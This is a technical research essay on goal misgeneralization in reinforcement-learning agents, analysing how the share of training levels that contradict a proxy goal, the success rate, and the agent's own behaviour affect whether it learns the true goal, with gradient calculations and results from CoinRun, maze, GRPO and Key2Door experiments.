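These examples are strong evidence that the designer's share can be the wrong quantity to measure, but weaker evidence that the findings on minority fractions fail for agents. In Monster Gridworld, agents trained on 100-step episodes met monster-free situations and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. More contradicting evidence fixed the problem, as it does for a classifier. The experiments by Suau and colleagues used small grid worlds and do not show how common the effect is in realistic settings. The agents in those experiments could no longer do a task after leaving their usual path. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish such shortcuts in a policy from shortcuts in the reward function, which are what a proxy goal amounts to.

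CoinRun may be an easy case for a fixed share of random-coin levels. An agent that runs to the right passes near many of the random coins whatever its goal, so the levels the designer adds reliably produce relevant experience. An agent whose behavior kept it away from such experience could learn much less from the same 2%.

### Letting training find the levels

To set the share of levels that contradict the proxy goal, a designer must first know which levels those are. Shah and colleagues doubt that designers can anticipate this, since they often fail to include the right variety even in image classification. Some features never change during training, so nobody thinks to vary them. They imagine an assistant that learns to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might learn to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings the way the user prefers. A designer in 2018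 would not have thought to include a pandemic in 2% of the training dialogues.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting the training process find the levels that contradict the proxy goal. A second component, the adversary, selects levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. As long as a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the adversary selects more of them. Once the mouse fetches the cheese wherever it is, regret in those levels falls and the adversary can select others. Training therefore determines the share of contradicting levels, and the designer does not have to identify the proxy goal in advance.

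The argument for this approach starts from the same weakness of averages as claim 1. An adversary that searches for high-regret levels can present contradicting levels more often than they occur in the original mix. Group DRO does something similar for classifiers, but it requires group labels and can only reuse existing images, while some adversaries can create new levels by editing old ones.

Abdel Sadek's team states that the method requires the designer to be able to train the agent in the contradicting levels once the adversary finds them, for instance in a simulator. The reward must also be reliable in those levels. This is a serious condition because designers are most likely to have specified the reward badly for unusual cases. If no level available before deployment separates the two goals, the designer may need a different approach, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar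 situations.

Current adversaries also fall short of the ideal. In the team's experiments, they usually preserved the true goal with a smaller share of contradicting levels than training on a fixed mix required, but they still tended to fail when those levels were rare enough. The team expects more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, so the method could improve as the agents become more dangerous. That is a reason to develop the method, but it doesn't yet show that designers can ignore the original share.

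### Where the views part

**What one episode teaches.** A minority fraction that is large enough for a classifier could be far too small for an agent if a failed episode teaches much less than a labelled image. A classifier gets the right answer from the label even when its own answer was wrong, whereas an agent that runs past a coin gets no reward and no indication of what it should have done. Having the relevant information in the training data may also not be enough. In Monster Gridworld, agents were rewarded for collecting apples and never for collecting shields, yet those trained on short episodes collected too many shields.

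The designer, the agent or an adversary could set the share, and more than one may influence it in the same training run. An experiment could settle much of this by recording the designer's share and the encounter rate throughout training. The designer's share would be a reasonable guide if the two moved together, but it would describe only the levels available if the encounter rate collapsed as the agent improved.

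A CoinRun agent gets its only reward at the end of a long series of actions, so training has to credit the earlier actions that led to it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxy goals on which progress comes more often than on the true goal. Classification has no obvious counterpart to this. In their Keys and Chests maze, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When levels instead had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. None of the three views, as originally presented, explains how many contradicting episodes it would take to correct such a habit.

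**Thresholds may differ between environments.** Claim 5 suggests that an easier proxy goal should require more contradicting evidence. Running right is about as easy as a goal can be, yet moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun, while agents in the maze kept going to a corner even when the reward's position varied considerably. The comparison is loose, because the CoinRun experiment varied how often the reward moved and the maze experiment varied how far. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that, with a fixed mix, the share of contradicting levels needed ranged from about 1% to about 10% across three grid worlds, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a safe default for other environments.

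## What a label teaches and what a reward teaches

At a fork in a maze, one branch leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. A label identifies the cheese branch whichever way the learner went, while an agent gets its reward of 1 only if it picks that branch. How much this disadvantages the agent depends on how often it already picks the cheese.

### One choice, with a label or with a reward

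Let the success rate $p$ be the probability that the current policy takes the action serving the true goal. With two actions, a network can compute this probability from a single score $z$, called a logit:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training raises $p$ by raising $z$. A supervised learner usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, and the push this puts on the logit is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log p = 1-p.$$

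The agent maximizes its expected reward. If the right action earns 1 and the other earns 0, the expected reward is simply $p$, and the push is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

The extra factor $p$ appears because the agent must produce a success before it can learn much from one. The gradient from the label is twice as large as the expected gradient from the reward at $p = 0.5$, and 100 times as large at $p = 0.01$.

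Only distinguishing levels contain such a fork, so both expressions need multiplying by the disambiguating share $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $p = 0.01$,

$$\alpha(1-p) = 0.02 \times 0.99 = 0.0198, \qquad \alpha\,p(1-p) = 0.02 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.000198.$$

The supervised learner gets a useful label once in 50 examples, while the agent succeeds in a distinguishing level once in 5,000 episodes.

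Both pushes change as $p$ rises, so the total training time needs an integral. If $z$ moves at a speed equal to the push, the time to get from $p = 0.01$ to $p = 0.5$ is

$$t_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0.01}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{p(1-p)^2} \approx \frac{5.6}{\alpha}, \qquad t_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0.01}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2} \approx \frac{108}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.02$, that is about 280 units of training with labels and 5,400 with rewards. The ratio is 19 instead of 100 because the agent's disadvantage shrinks as it improves. The agent spends nearly half of its training time going from a 1% success rate to 2%. To learn as fast as the supervised learner does at a 2% share, it would need a share of about 39%.

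Starting from $p = 0.001$, training takes $7.9/\alpha$ with labels and about $1{,}013/\alpha$ with rewards. The gap widens as the starting $p$ gets lower, because training time grows with the logarithm of $1/p$ for labels and with $1/p$ itself for rewards.

For simplicity, this calculation treats the choice as one score that the other 98% of levels don't change, although in a real network those levels probably strengthen the proxy goal. It follows the average update in small steps, without sampling noise, and assumes plain gradient ascent. It also assumes that the agent reaches the fork in every distinguishing level and gets its reward at once. Noise, delayed rewards and missed forks would usually slow learning further, so the calculation, if anything, underestimates how long the agent takes to learn.

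A critic doesn't remove the factor $p$. Suppose the critic correctly predicts an average reward of 0.01 at the fork. A success then has an advantage of 0.99 and a failure an advantage of −0.01. Failures push the agent away from the corner, but so weakly that the one success in 100 attempts supplies 99% of the average update. With two branches, ruling one out identifies the other, but the update makes almost no use of this because a failure's reward of 0 is so close to the critic's prediction. With ten branches, a zero reward rules out only the one the agent tried, whereas a label identifies the right one.

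### Reward spread

The same obstacle slows language models that train on rewards. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a model learns very little from a prompt if its attempts at that prompt all earn about the same reward. The relevant quantity is the reward spread, the standard deviation of reward over attempts at the same prompt or level. Let $V(x;w)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$ for a model with parameters $w$, let rewards $r$ lie between −1 and 1, and let the model's answer $y$ be $L$ tokens (word pieces) long. Then

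$$\|\nabla_w V(x;w)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma(x;w)\,\big(\text{STD}_y[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to a change in its parameters. The paper gives a similar bound for PPO, with an extra term that is zero at the start of each round of updates.

The bound does not depend on whether the expected reward is high or low. In a distinguishing level, the reward has no spread for an agent that always runs to the corner or for one that always fetches the cheese. The bound is only an upper limit. In the one-choice example, the spread at $p = 0.01$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 0.10$, and the push is the square of that, far below what an exponent of 2/3 would allow.

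Rescaling the updates does not help much. Most training uses an optimizer such as Adam, which enlarges small gradients but rescales the whole batch together, so a prompt with little spread still contributes little compared with the other prompts in its batch. For an agent with $\alpha = 0.02$, the 98% of levels that are ordinary can dominate the update even when the total is small.

To test whether the model might be failing only because it never tried the right answer, Razin's team built tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact average gradient. They first trained small image and text networks to spread their probability over several labels for each example. Then they gave each example a single correct label, which for some examples was not one of the earlier labels. On those examples, supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward, but training on rewards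 of 1 and −1 failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even though every update took the correct answer into account. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that learning takes time of order at least $1/\text{STD}^2$ with rewards and at most $\ln(1/\text{STD})$ with labels. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a small $p$, $\text{STD}^2$ is approximately $p$, so these are the growth rates from the one-choice calculation.

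On realistic text tasks, the effect appeared in some datasets but not in others. In three of the seven datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no spread in reward. One was NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. There, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 after training on rewards and 0.05 after supervised training. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews where most prompts already had plenty of spread or a high reward, the correlation was 0.72 after both kinds of training.

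Raising the learning rate, making the model's answers more random and adding a bonus for randomness each either left the training reward on NarrativeQA at about 0.10 or lowered it. Adding a supervised phase before the reward phase raised it to 0.54. With only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, the model still reached 96% of the reward it reached after a full supervised phase.

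That 1% is a share of ordinary training prompts, not a minority fraction. But the result does suggest a way to make a small minority fraction more effective. A designer who can demonstrate the right choice in a few distinguishing levels could raise $p$ there first, then rely on rewards for the rest. The experiments did not involve proxy goals, and the models, GPT-2 and T5-base, were small even for 2023.

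A warm start that lasts too long can bring the problem back. Once a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, it gives that answer on almost every attempt, right or wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of the groups of attempts had no spread at the worst point of training.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the role of $p$ directly. They rewarded a model only when its answer contained one particular film quotation. They first used supervised fine-tuning to make the quotation more likely in one copy of each model and to suppress it in another, then trained every copy with this reward. The table gives the success rate before and after the reward training, measured on 10,000 answers.

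| Model | Suppressed | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on the quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |

The task always required the same quotation, so the equivalent of $\alpha$ was 1, and a low $p$ alone was enough to stop learning. The largest unmodified model did worst because it never produced the quotation by chance. The cut-off varies between settings, however. On a competition mathematics problem, an unmodified model started at a success rate of 3.92%, slightly above the 3.52% that had been enough for the quotation, but stalled at 10.2%. It reached 92.2% when given partial credit for intermediate steps, which allows even failed attempts to receive different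 rewards.

Spread depends on the policy as well as the reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the same reward model can produce high variance for one starting policy and low variance for another, and that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a policy faster. Two agents can therefore learn very different amounts from correct rewards, even if they train on the same levels with the same $\alpha$.

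### Groups in which every attempt fails

Many developers of language models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt the model makes a group of $G$ attempts, and the algorithm computes the advantage of attempt $i$ from the group's own rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reduces the whole update to one formula. With $k$ successes, its direction runs from the average failure towards the average success, and the coefficient in front of that direction is the group's reward spread,

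$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

With eight attempts, $\sigma$ is 0.50 for four successes, 0.33 for one and 0 for none. The enlargement therefore helps only after the first success. The probability that a group contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G,$$

which for $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$ is 7.7%. If distinguishing levels make up 2% of training, about one group in 650 carries any information about the choice between the goals.

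In the one-choice example, GRPO with groups of eight gives an average push of 0.026 at $p = 0.01$. That is 2.6 times the push of the plain policy gradient, but a label would still push 38 times as hard as GRPO. The updates that do occur are also noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) formally makes the point that when only one attempt in a group succeeds, everything the model learns about succeeding comes from that attempt, including whatever was accidental about it.

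Small changes in $p$ matter a lot in this range. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a language model that solved 0.08% of school mathematics problems under one prompt, so that 99.4% of groups of eight would contain only failures. On the same problems, a prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and 80% of groups then carried a signal.

Prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward are common. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that they made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch while two language models trained on mathematics. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found mixed rewards in about 34% of groups of eight answers for the smallest model, and in 44% to 49% for the larger ones. Most of the smallest model's other groups were entirely wrong, but the share of useless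 groups that were entirely correct rose with model size.

One response is to filter such prompts out. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed rewards. Training then reached the same performance in fewer steps, but the step count leaves out the work of generating the attempts that the filter discards. When Le's team limited every method to the same number of attempts, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on a mathematics test with dynamic sampling and 83.0% with ordinary GRPO. With three to five times as many attempts, dynamic sampling reached 85.0%. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports that dynamic sampling requires more computation, and found that it held accuracy back after accuracy peaked around step 75.

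For goal learning, the filter changes what share of the update comes from distinguishing levels. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $p = 0.01$ again, 7.7% of the groups in distinguishing levels survive. If half of the groups in ordinary levels survive, the effective share drops from the designer's 2% to 0.3%. But an agent that pursues a proxy goal well will succeed almost every time in ordinary levels, so the filter removes most of those groups too. If only 5% of the groups in ordinary levels survive, the effective share rises to 3%. Filtering could therefore help or hurt, depending on how competent the agent already is in ordinary levels.

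Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, object to filtering because it can permanently discard hard prompts. They think most groups lack spread because the model made too few attempts. One model they tested solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems on the first attempt but 81.3% within 256 attempts. Their method gives more attempts to prompts with low success rates, and one version continues until it has enough successes. Training converged up to twice as fast on the same total budget. At $p = 0.01$, an agent needs 69 attempts at a level for an even chance of at least one success. A simulator can run that many if a person or an algorithm can identify which levels need them.

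A model can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Le's method penalizes every failed answer, but less at points where the model was unsure what to write next. The 8-billion-parameter model then scored 89.7% on the same test. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues studied prompts that stay unsolved for many steps and then suddenly become solvable. The model was more uncertain early in its failed attempts at these prompts than early in its failed attempts at prompts that stayed unsolved. Penalizing such failures more heavily raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 10.0 points on one competition test and 6.6 on another.

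These results weaken the claim that a model learns nothing from a failure. But a failure is still not equivalent to a label, because the penalty only moves probability away from what the model tried, and this helps only if some of that probability moves to the right answer. An agent that runs confidently to the corner may be an especially bad case, since it resembles the failures that Zhu's team associated with dead ends, in which there was little uncertainty early on.

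### Making a reward act more like a label

Some researchers change the objective. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that several algorithms maximize different functions of the same success rate, $p$. With rewards of 1 and 0, the basic policy gradient method REINFORCE maximizes $p$, and GRPO approximately maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the successful attempts, comes close to maximizing $\log p$, as supervised learning does. For any one prompt, the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ weighted by $1/p$ (*RL2ML*, 2026), so the two point in the same direction.

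*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns this into a training method, MaxRL. It averages the gradient over the successful attempts, where REINFORCE averages over all of them. With $T$ attempts, the expected weight on a prompt is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p},$$

which is 1 for a single attempt and approaches $1/p$ as $T$ grows. The table applies the different weights to the one-choice example.

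| Objective | Weight | Push at $p = 0.01$ | Time from $p = 0.01$ to $0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 0.0099 | $108/\alpha$ |
| GRPO, very large groups | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.099 | $20/\alpha$ |
| MaxRL, 8 attempts | $(1-(1-p)^8)/p$ | 0.076 | $17/\alpha$ |
| Labels | $1/p$ | 0.99 | $5.6/\alpha$ |

The last column counts updates, and each update under GRPO or MaxRL takes several attempts. Multiplying MaxRL's weight by $p(1-p)$ gives its push, which is the label's push, $(1-p)$, times the probability of at least one success in $T$ attempts. A better objective therefore removes the penalty for a success being rare, but the agent still has to find a success.

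The paper makes an unusually direct comparison of labels and rewards on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three image classifiers of the same type learned from it in different ways. One learned from labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. The other two, trained with REINFORCE and MaxRL, guessed a class and received a reward of 1 if it was right. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with many guesses per image, while MaxRL came close to the label-trained network once it had enough guesses. The data and the task were identical, so the poor result came from how REINFORCE used its rewards. In a separate experiment on a million generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than a version of REINFORCE with 128. The maze models had first gone through a short supervised phase to make sure that they sometimes succeeded.

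Davis and Recht doubt that any of these rescalings is best in general. All of them have the same optimum, a model that always answers correctly, and they are equivalent when there is only one question. The choice matters when many questions share one model's limited capacity and training time. This applies to an agent with 2% distinguishing levels, so giving more weight to low success rates looks promising, but the experiments on MaxRL did not include a proxy goal. Davis and Recht also stress that no rescaling helps if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, because training on successes then can't begin.

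### When success is common by accident

The large gap between labels and rewards depends on $p$ being small, and in CoinRun it may not be. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested collected 59% of randomly placed coins, only slightly more than a program that ignores them. If $p$ is 0.59, the reward's push is $0.59 \times 0.41 \approx 0.24$, close to the maximum of 0.25, and the label's push is 0.41. The label's push is then about 1.7 times the reward's, down from 100 times.

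Accidental coins may therefore explain why random placement in only 2% of training levels made a large difference to Langosco's agents. This is an inference from two separate experiments. Armstrong's team did not train on such levels with rewards, and Langosco's team did not publish the reward spread within a level.

The inference has a serious gap, because 59% is an average over levels. An agent could collect the coin on 59% of its attempts at every level, which would give plenty of spread within each level. It could also collect the coin every time in 59% of the levels, where the coin lies on its path, and never in the rest, which would give the same average with no spread within any level. The truth is probably in between, since CoinRun agents choose their actions with some randomness, and the timing of a jump can determine whether the agent collects the coin.

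An agent trained with PPO can learn something from differences between levels. A critic that does not use information about the coin predicts a similar return whether or not the coin is on the path, so running past an off-path coin yields a negative advantage. This discourages running past the coin, but the agent must still reach an off-path coin at least occasionally to learn what to do instead. When it reaches one by accident, the reward also reinforces the run to the right that led there, and so partly reinforces the proxy goal.

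Timing may also matter. Armstrong's figure comes from an agent that had already learned to run right. Langosco's agents met randomly placed coins from the start of training, before they had settled on any goal, and their success rate at that stage could have been quite different. If most of the effect came from early accidental successes, adding the same 2% of levels after the agents had learned to run right might achieve less.

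If accidents explain this, the same share of distinguishing levels should help less in a large maze, where a mouse that runs straight to the corner and stays there has a far lower $p$.

### Varying the success rate and the share separately

Clay's team varied $p$ but had no proxy goal and no mixture of levels. Langosco's and Abdel Sadek's teams varied $\alpha$ but did not set $p$, which depended on the environment and the agent. A single experiment could vary both. In the simplest version, each level would have one fork that every agent reaches. Researchers would set $p$ at the fork with a short supervised phase, set $\alpha$ through the level generator, and train one copy of each agent on labels and another on rewards. Repeated attempts at the same level would measure how much outcomes vary within it, which the CoinRun averages don't show.

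In such a test, one group of agents could have a share of 2% and a starting success rate of 10%, and a second group a share of 20% and a starting success rate of 1%. The one-choice calculation predicts that with labels, the second group should reach $p = 0.5$ more than five times as fast, in about 28 units of training against 154. With rewards, the two groups should take similar times, about 541 units for the second and 664 for the first, because early progress depends on the product of $\alpha$ and $p$. If the reward-trained agents instead behaved like the label-trained ones, a designer could apply the supervised findings with far less correction for the difference between labels and rewards.

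## How the agent's behavior changes the evidence it sees

The one-choice calculation assumed that the agent reaches the fork in every distinguishing level, but an agent that takes another route may never get there. Once it stops going down a corridor, it gets no more rewards from whatever lies at the end.

### Three shares that a fixed dataset keeps equal

In Waterbirds, minority images make up 5% of the dataset, so they also make up 5% of each pass through the data and 5% of the classifier's decisions. For an agent, three shares can differ from one another: the share of levels that are distinguishing (α), the share of episodes that reach the fork (the encounter rate), and the share of training steps spent in distinguishing levels (the step share).

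The designer sets only α directly. Suppose α is 10% and the fork in each distinguishing level lies on a detour. Early in training the agent wanders and takes the detour 30% of the time, but once it knows a quicker route it does so only 1% of the time. The encounter rate falls from

$$0.10 \times 0.30 = 3\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.1\%.$$

If the agent also picks the right branch on only 1% of its visits to the fork, it now succeeds there once in 100,000 episodes.

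Behavior can also enlarge the evidence, at least when measured in steps. In the maze where Abdel Sadek and colleagues usually put the cheese in the top left corner, an episode ends when the mouse collects the cheese or after 128 steps. A mouse that runs to an empty corner and waits there uses all 128. If ordinary episodes take 20 steps, which is an assumed figure and not a measured one, a 10% share of episodes fills

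$$\frac{0.10 \times 128}{0.10 \times 128 + 0.90 \times 20} = \frac{12.8}{30.8} \approx 42\%$$

of the steps. With ordinary episodes of 40 steps it would fill 26%. The step share drops back towards 10% as the mouse learns to fetch the cheese, because its episodes in distinguishing levels get shorter.

The share of data that comes from distinguishing levels also depends on how the training program allots steps. Suppose it gives every level 128 steps and restarts the level whenever an episode ends. Distinguishing levels would still supply 10% of the steps but only 1.7% of the episodes, because a failing mouse completes one episode in each distinguishing level and about six in each ordinary one.

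The mouse probably learns very little from most of the extra steps. Once the critic has learned to predict no reward for a mouse in an empty corner, waiting there has an advantage close to zero. Another of the team's mazes allows a rough check. In that maze, the episode ends as soon as the mouse reaches either the cheese (the true goal) or a dish (the proxy goal), so going to the dish adds no waiting time. Agents there needed an α of only about 1%, compared with about 10% in the corner maze. The two mazes differ in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that a larger step share makes up for a smaller α.

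Some levels add steps but no evidence. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, the level runs for the full 128 steps whatever the mouse does. Abdel Sadek's team treats the effect of such a level as equivalent to a slightly lower α.

### Policy confounding in the Frozen T-Maze

Agents may be less vulnerable to spurious features than classifiers because they try actions and observe the effects, whereas classifiers only get examples that someone else collected. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, mentions the resulting assumption that on-policy learning is immune to spurious correlations. But an agent can only try actions in the states its policy leads it to.

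Suau and colleagues built the Frozen T-Maze to demonstrate policy confounding, in which an agent's own policy creates the misleading correlation. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then has to cross the maze to whichever of the two goals at the far end has the same color. The reward is +1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start, so its network also receives past observations.

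Trained agents take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Other routes are just as short, but once an agent has settled on these two, its location is enough to identify the right goal. It can ignore the signal halfway through the maze without doing any worse.

An agent that wandered at random would visit the upper path with either signal, so its location would be a poor predictor of the goal. If a trained agent takes the "wrong" path for its signal in a share $q$ of episodes, location is misleading in only those episodes. So $q$ works like a minority fraction, except that it depends on the agent's behavior. The agent's habit of taking the path that matches its signal drives $q$ towards zero, even though the mix of green and purple signals does not change.

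The formal definition compares what the agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of state $s$ that the network uses, such as location alone. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in the predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward that follows when the agent gets there by its usual route. On the right, $\text{do}(\Phi(s))$ means putting the agent there regardless of how it would normally arrive. An agent that reaches the green goal by habit earns 1. An agent that someone puts at the green goal earns 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

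To test this, Suau's team trained agents with PPO and then added a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that slides an agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. Averaged over 10 runs, the return on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once the agents had committed to their two paths and could no longer choose the right goal after sliding.

The team also swapped the signal in the agents' stored observations and measured how much their action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the swap had a large effect in the upper right of the maze, near the goals. By 100,000 steps it had almost no effect there, although its effect at the start of the maze kept growing. The agents had learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped, because their newer episodes no longer required it. A classifier, by contrast, sees its minority images again on every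 pass through the data, even if it neglects them.

A second environment, Key2Door, shows how quickly the contradicting cases can disappear. The agent has to pick up a key near one end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the other end. It gets a reward of 1 at the door if it has the key and nothing otherwise, with a small penalty for each step. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often agents of different skill stand in the last cell before the door without the key. The advantages in the table are for a critic that uses only the agent's location.

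| Probability of taking the best action | Visits to the last cell without the key | Advantage of moving to the door without the key | Advantage of moving to the door with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | −0.695 | 0.305 |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | −0.882 | 0.118 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | −0.960 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | −0.985 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | below 0.1% | −0.994 | 0.006 |

In this cell, "move to the door" is the easy rule, and visits without the key contradict it. The share of such visits falls by a factor of more than 50 as the agent improves from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the corridor stays the same. If an agent that relies on location starts an episode in the last cell, it fails because it walks to the door without the key.

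These agents ignored part of their state and did not acquire a proxy goal. The same loss of evidence could still affect which goal an agent learns, because an agent that stops visiting the states where two goals differ gets no reward that favors one over the other.

### Keeping contradicting cases in the training data

Suau and colleagues tested several ways to keep an agent's experience varied. One was to use DQN, an off-policy method that stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, so it can learn from episodes that earlier versions of the agent produced. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 steps still performed optimally on the icy maze long after they had settled on a route. When the buffer held only the latest 10,000 steps, their performance on the ice declined because the buffer no longer contained steps from their early exploration.

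Random actions were another remedy. DQN normally started with only random actions and reduced their share to zero over 20,000 steps. When the team kept 10% of actions random to the end, agents with the small buffer also coped with the ice. For PPO, the team replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones, which prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze but was not enough in Key2Door.

This may be because the agent still rarely reaches the last cell without the key. In the two-action version of Key2Door described in the table, an agent that would otherwise always act correctly still takes the best action 90% of the time under this much noise, because half of the random actions are correct by chance. It would then lack the key on fewer than one in 1,000 visits to the last cell. The team's earlier version of the corridor differed somewhat, so this explanation is only plausible. More noise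 would produce more visits without the key, but too much changes which policy is best, and random actions can be dangerous outside a simulator.

In the 2025 paper, Suau found that the training signal itself makes a difference. Policy gradient methods can weight each action by its expected return, called its Q-value, or by its advantage. Suau proved that if the critic uses only the representation $\Phi(s)$, the advantage equals

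$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\big).$$

$P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the share of visits to $\Phi(s)$ that involve this exact state and action, and $\tilde Q$ is the average Q-value over the other visits. The formula gives common cases less weight and rare cases more. In the Key2Door table, as the agent improves, the advantage of the common case (moving to the door with the key) shrinks by a factor of about 50, while the penalty for the rare case (going without it) grows by less than half. Advantages therefore slow the growth of a habit more than they amplify the evidence against it.

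In all three of Suau's grid worlds, agents trained with advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained with Q-values did poorly in the altered ones. This seems to conflict with the earlier failures of PPO, which uses advantages by default. Suau attributes those failures to the way most PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If a batch contains only common cases, rescaling turns their tiny advantages back into large ones. Agents trained with rescaled advantages did fail in the altered Key2Door.

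Using advantages instead of Q-values does not change the exact policy gradient, so the benefit can only come from training on limited samples. Larger batches should therefore also help. They did in two of the environments, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. In that maze, agents trained with advantages also kept using a variety of routes, while those trained with Q-values settled on one route per signal. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more varied evidence rather than from how each case was weighted. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments and does not guarantee that agents trained this way will use the right features.

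### Ray interference

An agent can also fail to improve at a fork it reaches every time, if what it learns elsewhere pushes the same network in the opposite direction. The one-choice calculation left this out. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied this effect in *Ray Interference*, using a problem with two situations and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in situation 1, and action 2 earns the same reward in situation 2. The network has one weight for each situation and a shared weight that favors action 1 in both. Raising the shared weight therefore helps in situation 1 but hurts in situation 2.

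Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success rates in the two situations, and let $g_k = J_k(1-J_k)$, which is the $p(1-p)$ push from the one-choice example. If training follows the exact gradient of $J_1 + J_2$, then

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2.$$

The first term is what the network learns from situation 1, and the second is what it loses there because learning in situation 2 changes the shared weight. Suppose $J_1 = 0.05$ and $J_2 = 0.30$. The rate is $0.0045 - 0.0100 = -0.0055$, so the agent gets worse in situation 1 even though its rewards there are correct. Its performance there begins to recover only when $J_2$ is close to 1 and $g_2$ is almost zero. By then $J_1$ is lower than at the start, and total performance stays nearly flat for a long time.

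With labels, the same network at the same starting point behaves differently:

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = g_1\big[2(1-J_1) - (1-J_2)\big] = 0.0475 \times (1.90 - 0.70) \approx +0.057.$$

The interference between the two situations is as strong as before, but a low success rate no longer weakens the learning signal, so $J_1$ rises. Schaul's team proved that the supervised version of this problem has no plateaus. In simulations that started from low performance, 20% of the on-policy runs hit a very flat plateau. These plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network or when the training data came from uniformly random actions. With eight situations, agents typically learned the first few together and the rest one at a time. The time needed to overcome each successive plateau grew exponentially.

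Giving the two situations unequal weights adapts the example to rare levels. Let situation 1 be the fork in a distinguishing level, with weight $\alpha$, and situation 2 the fork in an ordinary level, with weight $1-\alpha$. The shared weight now represents a general tendency to take the branch to the corner. Success in distinguishing levels improves only if

$$2\alpha g_1 > (1-\alpha)g_2 \quad \text{(rewards)}, \qquad 2\alpha(1-J_1) > (1-\alpha)(1-J_2) \quad \text{(labels)}.$$

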